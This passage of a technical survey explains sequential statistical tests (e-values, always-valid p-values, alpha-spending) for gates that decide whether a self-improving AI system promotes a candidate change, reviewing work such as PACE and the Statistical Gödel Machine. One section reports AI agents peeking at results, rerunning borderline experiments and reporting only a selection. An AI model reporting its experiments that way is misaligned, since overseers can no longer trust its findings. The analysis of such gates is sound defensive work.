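The oldest remedy is a group-sequential plan, which fixes the number and timing of looks at the data in advance and sets a stricter threshold for each. Klim McPherson, who co-wrote the 1969 calculations, showed in 1974 that ten looks keep the total error at 5% if each uses a threshold of 1.07%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*. To keep 80% power, such a plan needs a maximum sample about 30% larger than a single test would, but it often stops before reaching that maximum.

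The thresholds can differ between looks. The O'Brien–Fleming design, common in medical trials, makes it very hard to stop early. With five looks, the result must exceed 4.56 standard errors at the first look but only 2.04 at the last, which is close to the usual 1.96. The final test is therefore almost as powerful as an ordinary one, but a candidate with a moderate gain will rarely pass early.

A group-sequential plan is awkward when people want to watch a dashboard continuously. Johari and colleagues therefore defined an always-valid p-value, for which the chance of a false positive stays at or below the chosen level whatever stopping rule the experimenter uses. *Peeking at A/B Tests* (2017) describes its use at Optimizely, where users could keep checking their results as before. The method relies on a running measure of evidence closely related to an e-process.

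Using data from more than 40,000 past experiments, Johari and colleagues compared their always-valid test, which can be stopped at any time, with a fixed-sample test whose designer had correctly guessed the size of the effect. The always-valid test sometimes finished sooner but could also need two to three times as many visitors. When the designer's guess was wrong by 30% or 50%, the always-valid test was typically much shorter. A self-improving system rarely knows in advance how large a candidate's gain will be, so the comparison with wrong guesses is closer to its situation.

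Other platforms show a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true effect. An ordinary 95% interval has that probability only for a single look. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that Adobe released to its customers after trials on simulated data and thousands of real experiments. A gate could promote a candidate as soon as the lower limit of such an interval rises above a chosen threshold.

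*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated survey experiments with no true effect and recalculated p-values after every ten respondents from 100 to 2,500, for a total of 241 looks. Conventional p-values produced far too many false positives, while always-valid p-values kept the false positive rate below 5%.

### Experiments run by AI agents

Lindon, who works at Netflix, argued in a 2026 article that AI agents bring back the same problems. His main example is the canary test, in which a company installs new software on a small random group of devices and withdraws it if performance falls. The company may monitor hundreds of measures at once and needs to act quickly, so checking the results only at a few planned times works poorly. An agent can now read the changed code, guess what caused a problem, write a fix and launch another canary test, repeating this until it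 finds the cause.

Such an agent may check results as they arrive, run follow-up tests when they are borderline, and report only a selection of them. Lindon attributes these errors to the agent optimising for an answer, not to any intent to mislead. Each false finding can then shape the agent's next hypothesis.

Lindon recommends anytime-valid tests within each experiment and limits on the false discovery rate across experiments, which he calls "the governance layer". He does not measure how often agents make these errors. A designer can also guard against peeking without anytime-valid tests, by hiding the results until the planned sample is complete and then using an ordinary test.

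Neither approach limits the errors that accumulate over many experiments. In *Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference*, Yao, Sun and Gang (2025) call this setting doubly sequential because data arrive over time within each test and new tests keep arriving. Their method accounts for both when controlling errors, and it lets the experimenter continue an unclear test or drop it without choosing a winner.

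### Stopping an evaluation in a self-improvement loop

The arithmetic of peeking applies to a gate that stops when the candidate takes the lead. Anyone can check a gate's stopping rule by reading its code, whereas researchers have to infer from behaviour whether people peek. Automation can also make peeking routine. In *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, the statistician Evan Miller describes testing software that could automatically stop an experiment at the first significant result.

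Extending an evaluation after a near miss has a similar effect. Suppose a gate runs its planned tasks. If the p-value is between 5% and 20%, it runs the same number again and tests all the results together at the 5% level. A worthless candidate now passes about 7% of the time. If the gate keeps extending after every near miss, that rate rises further.

Extending an experiment does no harm if the designer plans for it and adjusts the thresholds. Kohavi and Chen propose a group-sequential procedure for A/B tests that extends only selected experiments, reducing false positives and increasing power with a small increase in running time. According to Kohavi, Airbnb's search team uses a simpler method, setting its significance level at 1% and repeating any test with a p-value between 1% and 10%.

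Stopping early to reject a candidate cannot increase false promotions, but it can reduce power, and the loss depends on when the gate stops. A test of 2,300 tasks with 15% discordance has 80% power to detect a two-point gain. If the gate drops every candidate that is behind after 100 tasks, power falls to about 60%. If it waits until halfway to drop them, power falls by less than one point, and the gate still rejects nearly half of all worthless candidates then. Since most proposals may be worthless, this could save many tasks.

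An early decision depends on which tasks come first. Berman and colleagues found that A/B tests tend to run for whole weeks, which makes sense if weekend visitors behave differently from weekday visitors. Benchmarks can have a similar problem. In WebArena, for example, easier tasks tend to come first. A gate that may stop early should therefore draw its tasks in random order, so that the ones it has used fairly represent the rest.

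An experimenter who needs more evidence from an A/B test can also wait for new visitors, whereas a gate with 500 tasks eventually runs out of tasks. The next A/B test usually gets new visitors too, but a self-improvement loop often tests its next candidate on the same tasks whose results helped to shape that candidate. With an always-valid p-value, one candidate's results can be checked repeatedly, but the p-value does not correct for reusing tasks across candidates.

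## E-values: tests that can be stopped at any time

The always-valid tests that companies use for their websites rest on an argument about gambling. Suppose someone bets on the candidate one task at a time, at odds that are fair if it is no better than the incumbent. Luck alone rarely makes such a gambler rich, so getting rich is evidence that the candidate is better. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, call this testing by betting and trace it to the mathematician Jean Ville in 1939.

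### A bet on the candidate

The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and skips every task on which the two versions agree. Before each discordant task, the gambler stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth, between 0 and 1, on a win for the candidate. A win multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ. After *W* wins and *L* losses,

wealth = (1 + λ)ᵂ (1 − λ)ᴸ

If the candidate wins a discordant task with probability *q*, one bet multiplies the wealth by an average of *q*(1 + λ) + (1 − *q*)(1 − λ), which simplifies to 1 + λ(2*q* − 1). If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, *q* is at most 1/2, so this average is at most 1. On average, the wealth therefore stays the same if the change does nothing and shrinks if it does harm.

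An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The gambler's wealth after a fixed number of tasks is one example. An e-process is a running e-value that keeps this property whenever the evaluation stops, even if the results determine when to stop. The gambler's running wealth is an e-process. Quitting after a lucky streak does not raise its expected value, because the remaining bets are fair or losing when the null hypothesis is true.

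*E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes each bet as a share that costs a dollar and pays out a dollar or less on average if the null hypothesis is true, so the payout can depend on fractional scores as well as on wins and losses. If *x* is the candidate's score on a task minus the incumbent's, with both scores between 0 and 1, a gate can multiply its wealth by 1 + λ*x*. To test for a minimum gain *γ*, it can multiply by 1 + λ(*x* − *γ*), with λ small enough to keep the wealth from going negative. A noninferiority test replaces −*γ* with +*m*.

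### When to promote

Ville's inequality implies that, for any level α, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α if the candidate is no better than the incumbent.

To see why, take α = 0.05 and suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20 or when the tasks run out. The expected final wealth is at most 1. If the gambler reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those cases would add more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the average, and the other cases could not lower it because wealth is never negative. The same argument works for any number of tasks, so the 5% limit still holds if the tasks never run out.

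The gate can therefore check the wealth after every task and promote the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. The wealth may fall again if the evaluation continues, but the promotion remains valid because Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α under the null hypothesis by α. The reciprocal of the highest wealth so far is an always-valid p-value.

With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, each loss halves it, and the gate promotes the candidate when the wealth reaches 20. Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. Each loss cancels about 1.7 wins, so a candidate with one loss needs ten wins (nine leave the wealth at 19.2), and a candidate with ten losses needs 25.

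This rule is a little stricter than necessary. Even with unlimited tasks, a change with no effect reaches a wealth of 20 only about 4.1% of the time, partly because the wealth usually jumps past 20 rather than landing exactly on it. With at most 24 discordant tasks, the chance is 2.8%, and with at most ten it is 0.4%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to lower the threshold when the designer fixes a maximum sample size in advance. A gate that always stops by the 24th discordant task could use a threshold of 12.5 and still keep the error below 5%. Seven straight wins would then be enough, or eight wins with one loss. The gate may stop sooner, but it must not continue past the preset limit.

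### How much to bet

The 5% guarantee holds for any λ between 0 and 1, but the choice of λ strongly affects power. At λ = 1 the gambler stakes everything, which Ramdas and colleagues call "betting the farm". Five straight wins give a wealth of 32, but a single loss reduces it to zero, and no later evidence can restore it.

A smaller bet can fail more slowly. Wealth grows by multiplication, so what matters over many tasks is the average change in its logarithm:

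*q* ln(1 + λ) + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − λ)

With λ = 0.5, this is positive only when *q* is above ln 2 / ln 3, or about 63%. A candidate that wins 60% of discordant tasks is a real improvement, but the gambler's wealth will almost certainly shrink towards zero over a long evaluation. The expected wealth still grows because a few very lucky sequences produce enormous wealth, but each evaluation produces only one sequence. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) warns about this problem with constant bets.

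In the earlier example of 500 tasks, the candidate won 40 discordant tasks and lost 25, which gave a p-value of 0.04. A gambler with λ = 0.5 would finish those 65 tasks with a wealth of 0.33, less than the starting amount. At this λ, wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of discordant tasks, which corresponds to a true gain of 3.9 points when 15% of tasks are discordant. If the true gain is two points, the wealth has only about a 21% chance of ever reaching 20, however many tasks the gate has.

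The best fixed bet makes the average change in the logarithm as large as possible. Setting its derivative to zero gives *q*/(1 + λ) = (1 − *q*)/(1 − λ), and therefore

λ = 2*q* − 1

This is called the Kelly bet. According to *Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning* (2016), it produces more long-run wealth than any other fixed fraction. Since *q* is 1/2 + Δ/(2*d*), the best bet equals the true gain Δ divided by the share of discordant tasks *d*. A bet of 0.5 is best for a candidate that wins three quarters of its discordant tasks, like the biased coin in an example from *Hedging in Sequential Experiments* (2024).

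The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. Dividing it by the average change per discordant task gives the approximate number of discordant tasks needed. With 15% discordance, the average total number of tasks is:

| True gain | Share of discordant tasks won | Best bet | Tasks with the best bet | Tasks with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 53% | 0.07 | 9,000 | wealth shrinks |
| 2 points | 57% | 0.13 | 2,200 | wealth shrinks |
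| 4 points | 63% | 0.27 | 560 | 7,600 |
| 5 points | 67% | 0.33 | 350 | 510 |
| 10 points | 83% | 0.67 | 80 | 90 |

The true gain is not known in advance, so the best bet cannot be chosen ahead of time. One remedy is to divide the starting wealth equally among several gamblers who bet different fractions of their money, then add up what they have. The total, called a mixture, is still an e-process. With five gamblers, it is always at least a fifth of what the best of them would have had by starting with all the money. In the example with 40 wins and 25 losses, a mixture of λ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 ends with a wealth of 3.2, which is about ten times as much as λ = 0.5 alone but still well short of 20.

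The gambler can also adjust each bet to past results, as long as the bet is placed before its own result is known. *Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies* (2026) describes several such methods. The GRAPA method bets the fraction of wealth that would have worked best so far, which here is wins minus losses, divided by the number of discordant tasks. After only wins, that fraction is 1, so the next loss would wipe out the wealth. The Krichevsky–Trofimov bet avoids this by adding one to the denominator. After 12 wins and three losses, it stakes 9/16 of the wealth. In a gate, the bet should be zero whenever losses outnumber wins. Otherwise, these formulas would give a negative stake, which is a bet against the candidate, and a harmful candidate could build up wealth and pass.

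### E-values compared with p-values

*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) calls e-values and p-values statistical cousins. A small p-value and a large e-value are both evidence against the null hypothesis, and 1 divided by an e-value is always a valid p-value. They differ most usefully in how a gate can combine evidence.

E-values from successive stages can be multiplied. Suppose a candidate reaches an e-value of 6 on its first 100 tasks, and the gate then tests it on 100 fresh ones, where it reaches 4. The product, 24, is enough to promote the candidate at the 5% level, even though the gate extended the evaluation only because the first result looked promising. Multiplying p-values is not valid. If a gate promoted whenever the product of two independent p-values was 0.05 or less, a change with no effect could pass 20% of the time.

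A designer can also average e-values, however strongly they depend on each other. If two language-model judges mark the same answers and their marks give e-values of 30 and 12, the average of 21 is still an e-value. The average can be weighted, but the designer has to choose the weights before seeing the results. A gate that used whichever judge gave the larger e-value would lose the guarantee.

Gaining these advantages can reduce a test's power. In the example where 40 wins and 25 losses gave a p-value of 0.04, even the best fixed bet in hindsight would have reached an e-value of only 5.7. For a true gain of two points, a sign test on 2,300 tasks has 80% power. A gambler who knew the true gain and used the best bet would reach an e-value of 20 within those tasks only about 65% of the time.

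With a limit of about 3,300 tasks, the gambler's chance also rises to 80%. The betting gate would then use an average of about 1,900 tasks on a candidate with that gain, which is fewer than the sign test uses. But it would use nearly all 3,300 on most worthless candidates, so if only 20 of 1,000 proposals are real improvements, it would use about 40% more tasks overall than the sign test. Early stopping saves tasks in such a run only if the gate also abandons candidates that are doing badly.

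*Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) makes a similar comparison at the 1% level. A fixed-sample test needed 2,676 observations for 95% power, while a sequential test checked only once, at the same sample size, had 73% power. When the experimenter could stop early or continue past that size, the sequential test needed fewer observations on average. A gate with a fixed evaluation set can stop early but cannot continue past the last task.

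Part of the loss comes from the choice of e-value. Ramdas and Wang point out that any 5% test can be written as an e-value that equals 20 if the test rejects and 0 otherwise, with the same power. That e-value is useless for further testing because multiplying a zero by later evidence still gives zero. Statisticians usually prefer e-values whose logarithm grows quickly, which is different from maximising the chance of passing a threshold by a given date.

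Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, argue that a test can allow early stopping without losing power. In their example with 100 observations, an ordinary test had 91% power. The standard sequential test had 79% power even when it used the true effect size, and 47% when it had to learn the effect size from the data. They show how to turn any planned test into a sequential one that gives the same result at the end. At each step, the sequential test calculates the probability that the planned test will reject, assuming that the remaining data come from the null hypothesis.

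A sign test planned for 20 discordant tasks requires 15 wins. Before any results, a fair coin has a 2.1% chance of reaching 15. After 12 wins and three losses, the candidate needs at least three wins from the last five tasks, which a fair coin gives half the time. Dividing the current probability by the starting one gives an e-value, here 0.5/0.0207, or about 24. The gate can already promote the candidate, whereas the wealth from λ = 0.5 has reached only 16. This gate also promotes every candidate that the planned test would have promoted, and its error is still at most 5%.

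The early promotion was possible because the planned test used only 2.1% of the allowed 5%. Had it used the full 5%, the gate could have promoted early only once the final result was certain. Koning and van Meer show that a gate can also use the current probability as the significance level for a further test on new data. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, also calculate this probability and stop the test when it passes a threshold. They report that this has near-optimal power and needs substantially fewer samples when there is a real effect.

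These methods require a planned sample size. A p-value remains a good choice for a gate that always runs the same number of tasks and tests the results once, as *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) also concludes. E-values are more useful when evaluations vary in length or have several stages.

### Choosing among prepared configurations

AI researchers used e-processes to choose system settings before they applied e-processes to self-improvement. *Adaptive Learn-then-Test* (Zecchin, Park and Simeone, 2024) starts with a list of configurations, such as prompts, and looks for those whose true error rate is below a target. An earlier method, Learn-then-Test, calculated a p-value for each configuration after following a fixed testing plan. The adaptive version keeps a separate e-process for each configuration, so it can run more tests on those that look best and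 stop when it has found enough.

In one experiment, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote prompts for a smaller Llama model, and the aim was to find reliable prompts, meaning those with an error rate of 20% or less. In three quarters of the rounds, the method tested the prompt with the most wealth among those it had not yet accepted, and in the rest it chose a prompt at random. It found half of the reliable prompts within 1,000 rounds, while choosing at random in every round found less than 10%. In another experiment, with 20 control programs for a simulated running robot, testing mainly the programs with the most wealth raised the share of reliable programs found from 32% to 85%.

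Zecchin and colleagues compare each configuration with a fixed target, not with an incumbent that changes after every promotion. They also list all the configurations before testing begins, so results can affect only which one the method tests next. In a self-improvement loop, results can also affect what later candidates contain.

### PACE

PACE, the gate that ZayxShawn proposed in 2026, applies the bet to a self-improving agent. In each round, a separate language model suggests one edit to the agent's prompt. PACE resets its wealth to 1, runs both prompts on the same tasks and stakes half of its current wealth on each discordant task. If the wealth reaches 20, the new prompt replaces the old one and the comparison stops. If the tasks run out first, the old prompt stays.

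The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and their main task was solving school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The gate used the same 40 evaluation problems in every round, and another 120 problems formed an audit set.

In one set of experiments, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the starting prompt, so that removing it would be a large and known improvement. Each gate ran with five random seeds on the two larger models, because the smallest could not solve the problems even without the instruction. In the other experiments, nobody planted an improvement, and the agents answered with a temperature of 0.7, which made their scores noisier. Those used three seeds. The accuracy changes come from the audit set, in percentage points:

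| Experiment and model | Promotions per run, keep-if-better | False | Accuracy change | Promotions per run, PACE | False | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, 1.5 billion | 3.4 | 42% | +57 | 1.0 | 0% | +57 |
| Planted, 3 billion | 3.0 | 30% | +54 | 1.0 | 0% | +74 |
| Not planted, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −5 | 0.3 | 33% | 0 |
| Not planted, 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3 | 0.3 | 33% | −1 |
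| Not planted, 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 | none made | 0 |

When an improvement was planted, PACE promoted it and nothing else in every run. On the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE averaged 20 points better than keep-if-better, but ZayxShawn does not claim a reliable advantage because keep-if-better's results had a standard deviation of 30 points between seeds, compared with four for PACE. Under keep-if-better, 33% of promotions were harmful on the smaller of the two models and 10% on the larger.

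Without a planted improvement, PACE made two promotions in nine runs, and the audit classed both as false. Each 33% figure is an average over three runs, only one of which had a promotion. Keep-if-better changed the prompt constantly, but it is less clear that the changes did harm. The 3-point loss on the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of seven points, and preregistered runs in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) did not reproduce PACE's reported degradation.

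The results were similar on a second set of arithmetic problems, SVAMP, and on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, again with three seeds. Without a planted improvement, keep-if-better made 12 to 16 promotions per run, of which 67% to 93% were false, and PACE made none.

The planted improvement was so large that we can learn little from these experiments about modest gains. On 40 tasks, a candidate must lead by at least eight tasks, or 20 points, to pass, so PACE would reject a real five-point improvement almost every time. ZayxShawn also varied α from 0.01 to 0.10 and the evaluation set from 20 to 80 tasks, and PACE always found the planted improvement. But that improvement was about 57 points, so the candidate would be expected to lead by 11 tasks even on a set of 20. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, with a true gain of about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average.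 Keep-if-better gained the full 18, but 17% of its promotions were harmful.

A fixed-sample paired test did just as well as PACE when there was a planted improvement. When there was none, it also made fewer than one promotion per run, as did a gate that controlled the false discovery rate. The large reduction in false promotions therefore came from requiring strong evidence, not from the ability to stop early. ZayxShawn writes that the fixed-sample test did worse when the settings varied, but gives no figures.

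PACE also used 18% fewer evaluations than keep-if-better on the 1.5-billion-parameter model (1,712 compared with 2,080). ZayxShawn attributes this to early stopping. But the published algorithm stops early only when it promotes a candidate. This happened once per run and could save at most 40 tasks, or 80 attempts if each version counts separately. Most of the reduction must come from something else, perhaps a rule for abandoning weak candidates that the published algorithm leaves out.

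PACE's theorem covers one candidate whose discordant results are no better than fair coin flips, given all the data the gate has already received. Reusing the 40 problems can break this condition, because earlier results on them can shape later prompts. The theorem does not cover this reuse, and ZayxShawn relies on the experiments to show that it does little harm. Hu and Tang add that choosing the best of several candidates before the test also breaks the guarantee.

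Even with fresh tasks every time, the 5% limit would apply to each candidate and not to the whole run, because PACE resets its wealth to 1 for each comparison.

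## Dividing an error budget so that no false promotion occurs

A designer who wants to avoid even one false promotion in a whole run can set a total error budget and divide it among the tests. With a budget of 5%, the probability of at least one false promotion, called the family-wise error rate, is at most 5%.

Wu and colleagues chose this strict standard because a promoted change stays in the system and later changes build on it, so one harmful promotion can lower performance permanently. If no promotion is false, each incumbent is better than the one before it, so the last is better than the first. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*. Their gate calculates a minimum gain for each promotion. If the error allowances of all the steps add up to at most 5%, the total improvement is at least the sum of those minimum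 gains with 95% probability.

### Adding up the levels

When the designer knows that a run will have at most *n* tests, the simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the budget δ equally so that each test has level δ/*n*, as in the earlier example of 1,000 tests.

The proof works for any way of dividing the budget. Let *V* be the number of false promotions in the run, and α_k the level of the *k*th test. The probability of at least one false promotion cannot exceed the average number of them, and a worthless candidate passes the *k*th test with probability at most α_k. Therefore

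P(V ≥ 1) ≤ E[V] ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ = δ

*Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) points out that this argument does not require independent tests. But each test must be valid given everything before it, including the results that influenced the change being tested. Using fresh tasks for every test meets this condition, but reusing tasks may not.

The Bonferroni correction stops working after the *n*th test, because the budget is then empty. A self-improving system may have no planned last test, so it needs levels that add up to δ however long it runs. One such schedule is

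α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

Since 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), neighbouring terms cancel when we add the levels. The first *K* levels add up to δ(1 − 1/(*K* + 1)), which is below δ for every *K*. Statisticians call this way of dividing the budget alpha-spending.

The table shows the levels for a budget of 5%. The fourth column gives the average number of tasks a gambler making the best bet needs to confirm a true gain of two points. The last column gives the power of a sign test on 500 tasks when the true gain is four points. Both columns are for the case where 15% of tasks are discordant.

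| Test | Level | Wealth needed | Tasks for a two-point gain | Power for a four-point gain on 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | 40 | 2,800 | 64% |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 2,200 | 5,800 | 16% |
| 100th | 0.000005 | 202,000 | 9,100 | 2% |
| 1,000th | 0.00000005 | 20 million | 12,600 | 0.1% |

The thousandth candidate needs 500,000 times as much wealth as the first but only about 4.6 times as many tasks. Wealth grows by multiplication, so the number of tasks depends on the logarithm of the target wealth, which rises from 3.7 to 16.8. A gambler who bets half of their current wealth each time reaches the first candidate's target of 40 after ten straight wins and the thousandth's target of 20 million after 42.

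If the evaluation set cannot grow, late candidates have little chance of promotion. With 75 discordant tasks out of 500, the first candidate passes with 47 wins, a lead of 3.8 points. The thousandth needs 61 wins, a lead of 9.4 points. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) describes this loss of power as the main weakness of alpha-spending and the reason statisticians developed methods such as alpha-investing, in which each promotion restores part of the budget.

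### Making the budget last longer

A designer can choose a schedule that falls more slowly. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses δ/[*Zk* ln²(*k* + 1)], where *Z* is about 3.39. At the thousandth test, the level is about six times higher than under the schedule in the table, but this reduces the number of tasks needed by only about 11%, because that number depends on the logarithm of the level. At the tenth test, the level is lower than under the table's schedule, 0.00026 instead of 0.00045.

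Sengupta notes that replacing the constant *Z* with 2, which looks like a natural choice, makes the levels add up to 1.69 times the budget. A designer who thought the limit was 5% would actually have a limit of about 8.5%.

Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, study two ways of wasting less of the error budget. One reuses the error level assigned to each promoted candidate in later tests. This is safe because a correct promotion uses none of the budget, and after a false one the run has already failed by the family-wise standard, which does not count further errors. In simulations, reuse barely helped when real improvements were scattered through the run, because most of the recycled budget went to testing worthless candidates.

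Their other method, ADDIS-Spending, moves down the schedule only after a p-value in a middle range, such as 0.25 to 0.5. To compensate, it multiplies every level by the width of that range, here 0.25. If no candidate had any effect, about a quarter of p-values would fall in the range, so the thousandth test would use roughly the 250th level of the schedule. Even after multiplying by 0.25, that level is about four times what plain alpha-spending would give the same test. Clearly harmful candidates usually have p-values near 1, so they rarely use up a level. However, the proof assumes independent p-values, which plain alpha-spending does not require.

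A gate that evaluates several candidates at once must also set a level for one candidate before the tests of the others have finished. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (Yao, Robertson and Jaki, 2026) solves this problem for medical trials in which new treatments can join at any time. Its version of ADDIS-Spending counts every unfinished earlier test as if it had already used up a level.

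### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues build alpha-spending into a procedure for accepting changes:

1. The system screens proposals on development data, using any rule it likes.
2. It freezes a promising candidate and the incumbent, along with the performance measure and the test.
3. It reserves the next level in the schedule before seeing any confirmation data.
4. It compares the two versions on fresh data and promotes the candidate only if the test passes at that level.
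5. It records the result, and a failed test still uses up its level.

Screening uses none of the error budget because a screen cannot promote anything. It also makes the levels fall more slowly, since *k* counts confirmations, not proposals. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, a candidate passed the screen if at least three of four observations favoured it. A change with no effect passes such a screen 31% of the time.

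This method of dividing the budget is not new, and Wu and colleagues treat ordinary alpha-spending as equivalent to their own gate. The procedure mainly specifies what the system must fix in advance and which tests it must count.

The count has to continue across the system's whole lifetime. If a crash or a new session resets *k* to 1, each session gets its own 5% budget, and the chance of a false promotion across ten sessions could reach 40%. Stopping a confirmation that is going badly and restarting it would also erase unlucky results, so the system has to deduct a test's share of the budget when the test opens rather than when it finishes. A gate that uses an e-process can pause an evaluation and resume from the same wealth without a new deduction, but resetting the wealth to 1 starts a new test.

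For the same reason, each resubmission of a candidate must use part of the error budget. Suppose a proposer submits one worthless patch 20 times under different names, and each time the gate tests it on fresh tasks at the 0.025 level. The chance that the patch passes at least once is about 40%. If each attempt instead takes its level from the budget, the 20 levels add up to less than 0.05, so that chance stays below 5%.

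### What the stricter gate gained and lost

In the earlier numerical-solver experiment, the program chose among seven settings of Simpson's rule, which estimates the area under a curve from evenly spaced points. The 36 tasks were integrals with known answers, and the program solved a task if its error was within a set tolerance. Wu and colleagues could therefore calculate the true gain of every change exactly.

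With a tolerance of 0.001, 76.5% of runs that relied on the eight-task screen alone made a false promotion. Wu and colleagues observed no false promotions with the gate, which used about nine times as many evaluations. This comparison mostly measures the value of retesting on fresh tasks, because the screen-only runs had no second test.

Their synthetic runs, each with 40 proposals, isolate the effect of dividing the budget. In the basic setting, a proposal had a 25% chance of a large gain, a 20% chance of a gain of 0.05, a 30% chance of no effect and a 25% chance of a loss of 0.10. One gate tested every confirmation at the 5% level, and the other divided a 5% error budget across the whole run, using the schedule in the table above. Final utility is the sum of the true gains and losses from all the changes promoted in a run.

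| Large gain | Gate | Runs with a false promotion | Real improvements promoted per run | Final utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 5.4 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | 5% per run | 0.15% | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 1.3 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 5% per run | 0.15% | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Dividing the budget reduced the final utility by about 4% when the large gains were 0.25, and by about 74% when they were 0.10. It also increased the number of evaluations, by 20% in the first case, partly because good candidates that could not reach the higher threshold continued to the limit of 512 observations.

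Almost all the errors the whole-run gate prevented were harmless, as the earlier breakdown of these runs showed. In each setting in the table, only one run in 2,000 promoted a harmful change under the per-test gate, and none did under the whole-run gate.

The per-test gate also made far fewer errors than its guarantee allowed for forty tests at the 5% level, with an error in fewer than 4% of runs. Many candidates never reached confirmation, and the betting test, which the gate checked only three times, passed a change with no effect about 1% of the time. The designer could not have relied on this in advance, but in these simulations the stricter gate gave up real improvements to reduce an error rate that was already below 5%.

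Wu and colleagues then calculated how often a candidate with a true gain of 0.10 would pass confirmation within 512 observations. They compared their fixed bet of 0.2 with a mixture of six bets and with the most powerful test possible:

| Confirmation | Fixed bet | Mixture | Best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, at the 5% level | 29% | 26% | 73% |
| 1st in the schedule | 24% | 18% | 62% |
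| 2nd | 15% | 8% | 45% |
| 10th | 5% | 2% | 15% |
| 40th | 1% | 0.4% | 4% |

A better test would detect the improvement more often, but on the tenth confirmation even the best test would miss it 85% of the time. By the sample-size formula used earlier, 80% power on that confirmation would require about 1,700 observations. The screen further reduces the chance of promoting the improvement, because it passes only 39% of such candidates.

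Wu and colleagues also tried the procedure on real training in the image-classifier run described earlier, which they limited in advance to two confirmations. The gate promoted the first candidate and rejected the second, and neither decision was close. The first candidate would have passed even as the millionth test, so the run shows that the procedure works in practice but provides little evidence about the effect of shrinking levels.

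The fresh data in that run were new random draws from a fixed pool of ImageNet-100 images, so an image could appear again. The program made the draws after freezing the candidate, so earlier results could not affect which images it drew. The guarantee therefore covers average performance on that pool, not on other images.

Such testing can be too slow to use in practice. Sengupta added a gate based on this method to a software-repair agent but left it out of the live runs for this reason.

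### Results that the current version withdraws

The 2025 version of Wu and colleagues' paper also reported certified gains in image classification on CIFAR-10 and in LunarLander, a simulated landing game. The current version no longer counts the CIFAR-10 gains as certified, because their lower confidence bounds were negative. It also notes that the plotted LunarLander bounds stay below zero, so they do not support the promotion.

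The CIFAR-10 gain was 2.35 percentage points over 25 pairs of training runs. A difference in accuracy can range from −100 to +100 points. A bound that assumes only this range, such as the Hoeffding bound in the 2025 version, has a margin of error of about 43 points with 25 pairs at the 10% level. Certifying a gain of two or three points would take thousands of pairs, or a test that uses how little the results varied.

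The current version keeps a 40-round learning run only as exploratory evidence, because the record does not show that the run's decisions came from a valid test. It also drops the claim that charging by confirmation makes a gate more powerful in general. The 2025 evidence for that claim was a test in which the researchers added four points to the candidate's accuracy at confirmation. Only the new schedule accepted the candidate, but the older schedule's first confirmation came two rounds later, when its level was already lower.

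The 2025 e-value gate also wrongly carried its wealth over from one candidate to the next. Once a real improvement had pushed the wealth past the threshold, a worthless candidate that came next could start above the threshold and pass with hardly any evidence of its own. In the current version's calculations, each candidate starts with a wealth of 1.

### Why promotions can run out

Wu and colleagues also prove that a gate of this kind can make only finitely many promotions if the evidence from each test is limited. For example, a gate might use at most 20 discordant tasks per candidate. A perfect candidate always wins all 20, while a change with no effect does so with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. No sequence of results is more than 2²⁰ times as likely for a real improvement as for a change with no effect. So if a change with no effect passes with probability at most α_k,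 a real improvement passes with probability at most 2²⁰α_k.

In general, let *C* be the largest possible value of that ratio. Adding up the probabilities over the whole run gives

expected number of promotions ≤ C(α₁ + α₂ + …) ≤ Cδ

The expected number is finite, so the run will almost surely make a last promotion, even if the proposer keeps finding real improvements forever.

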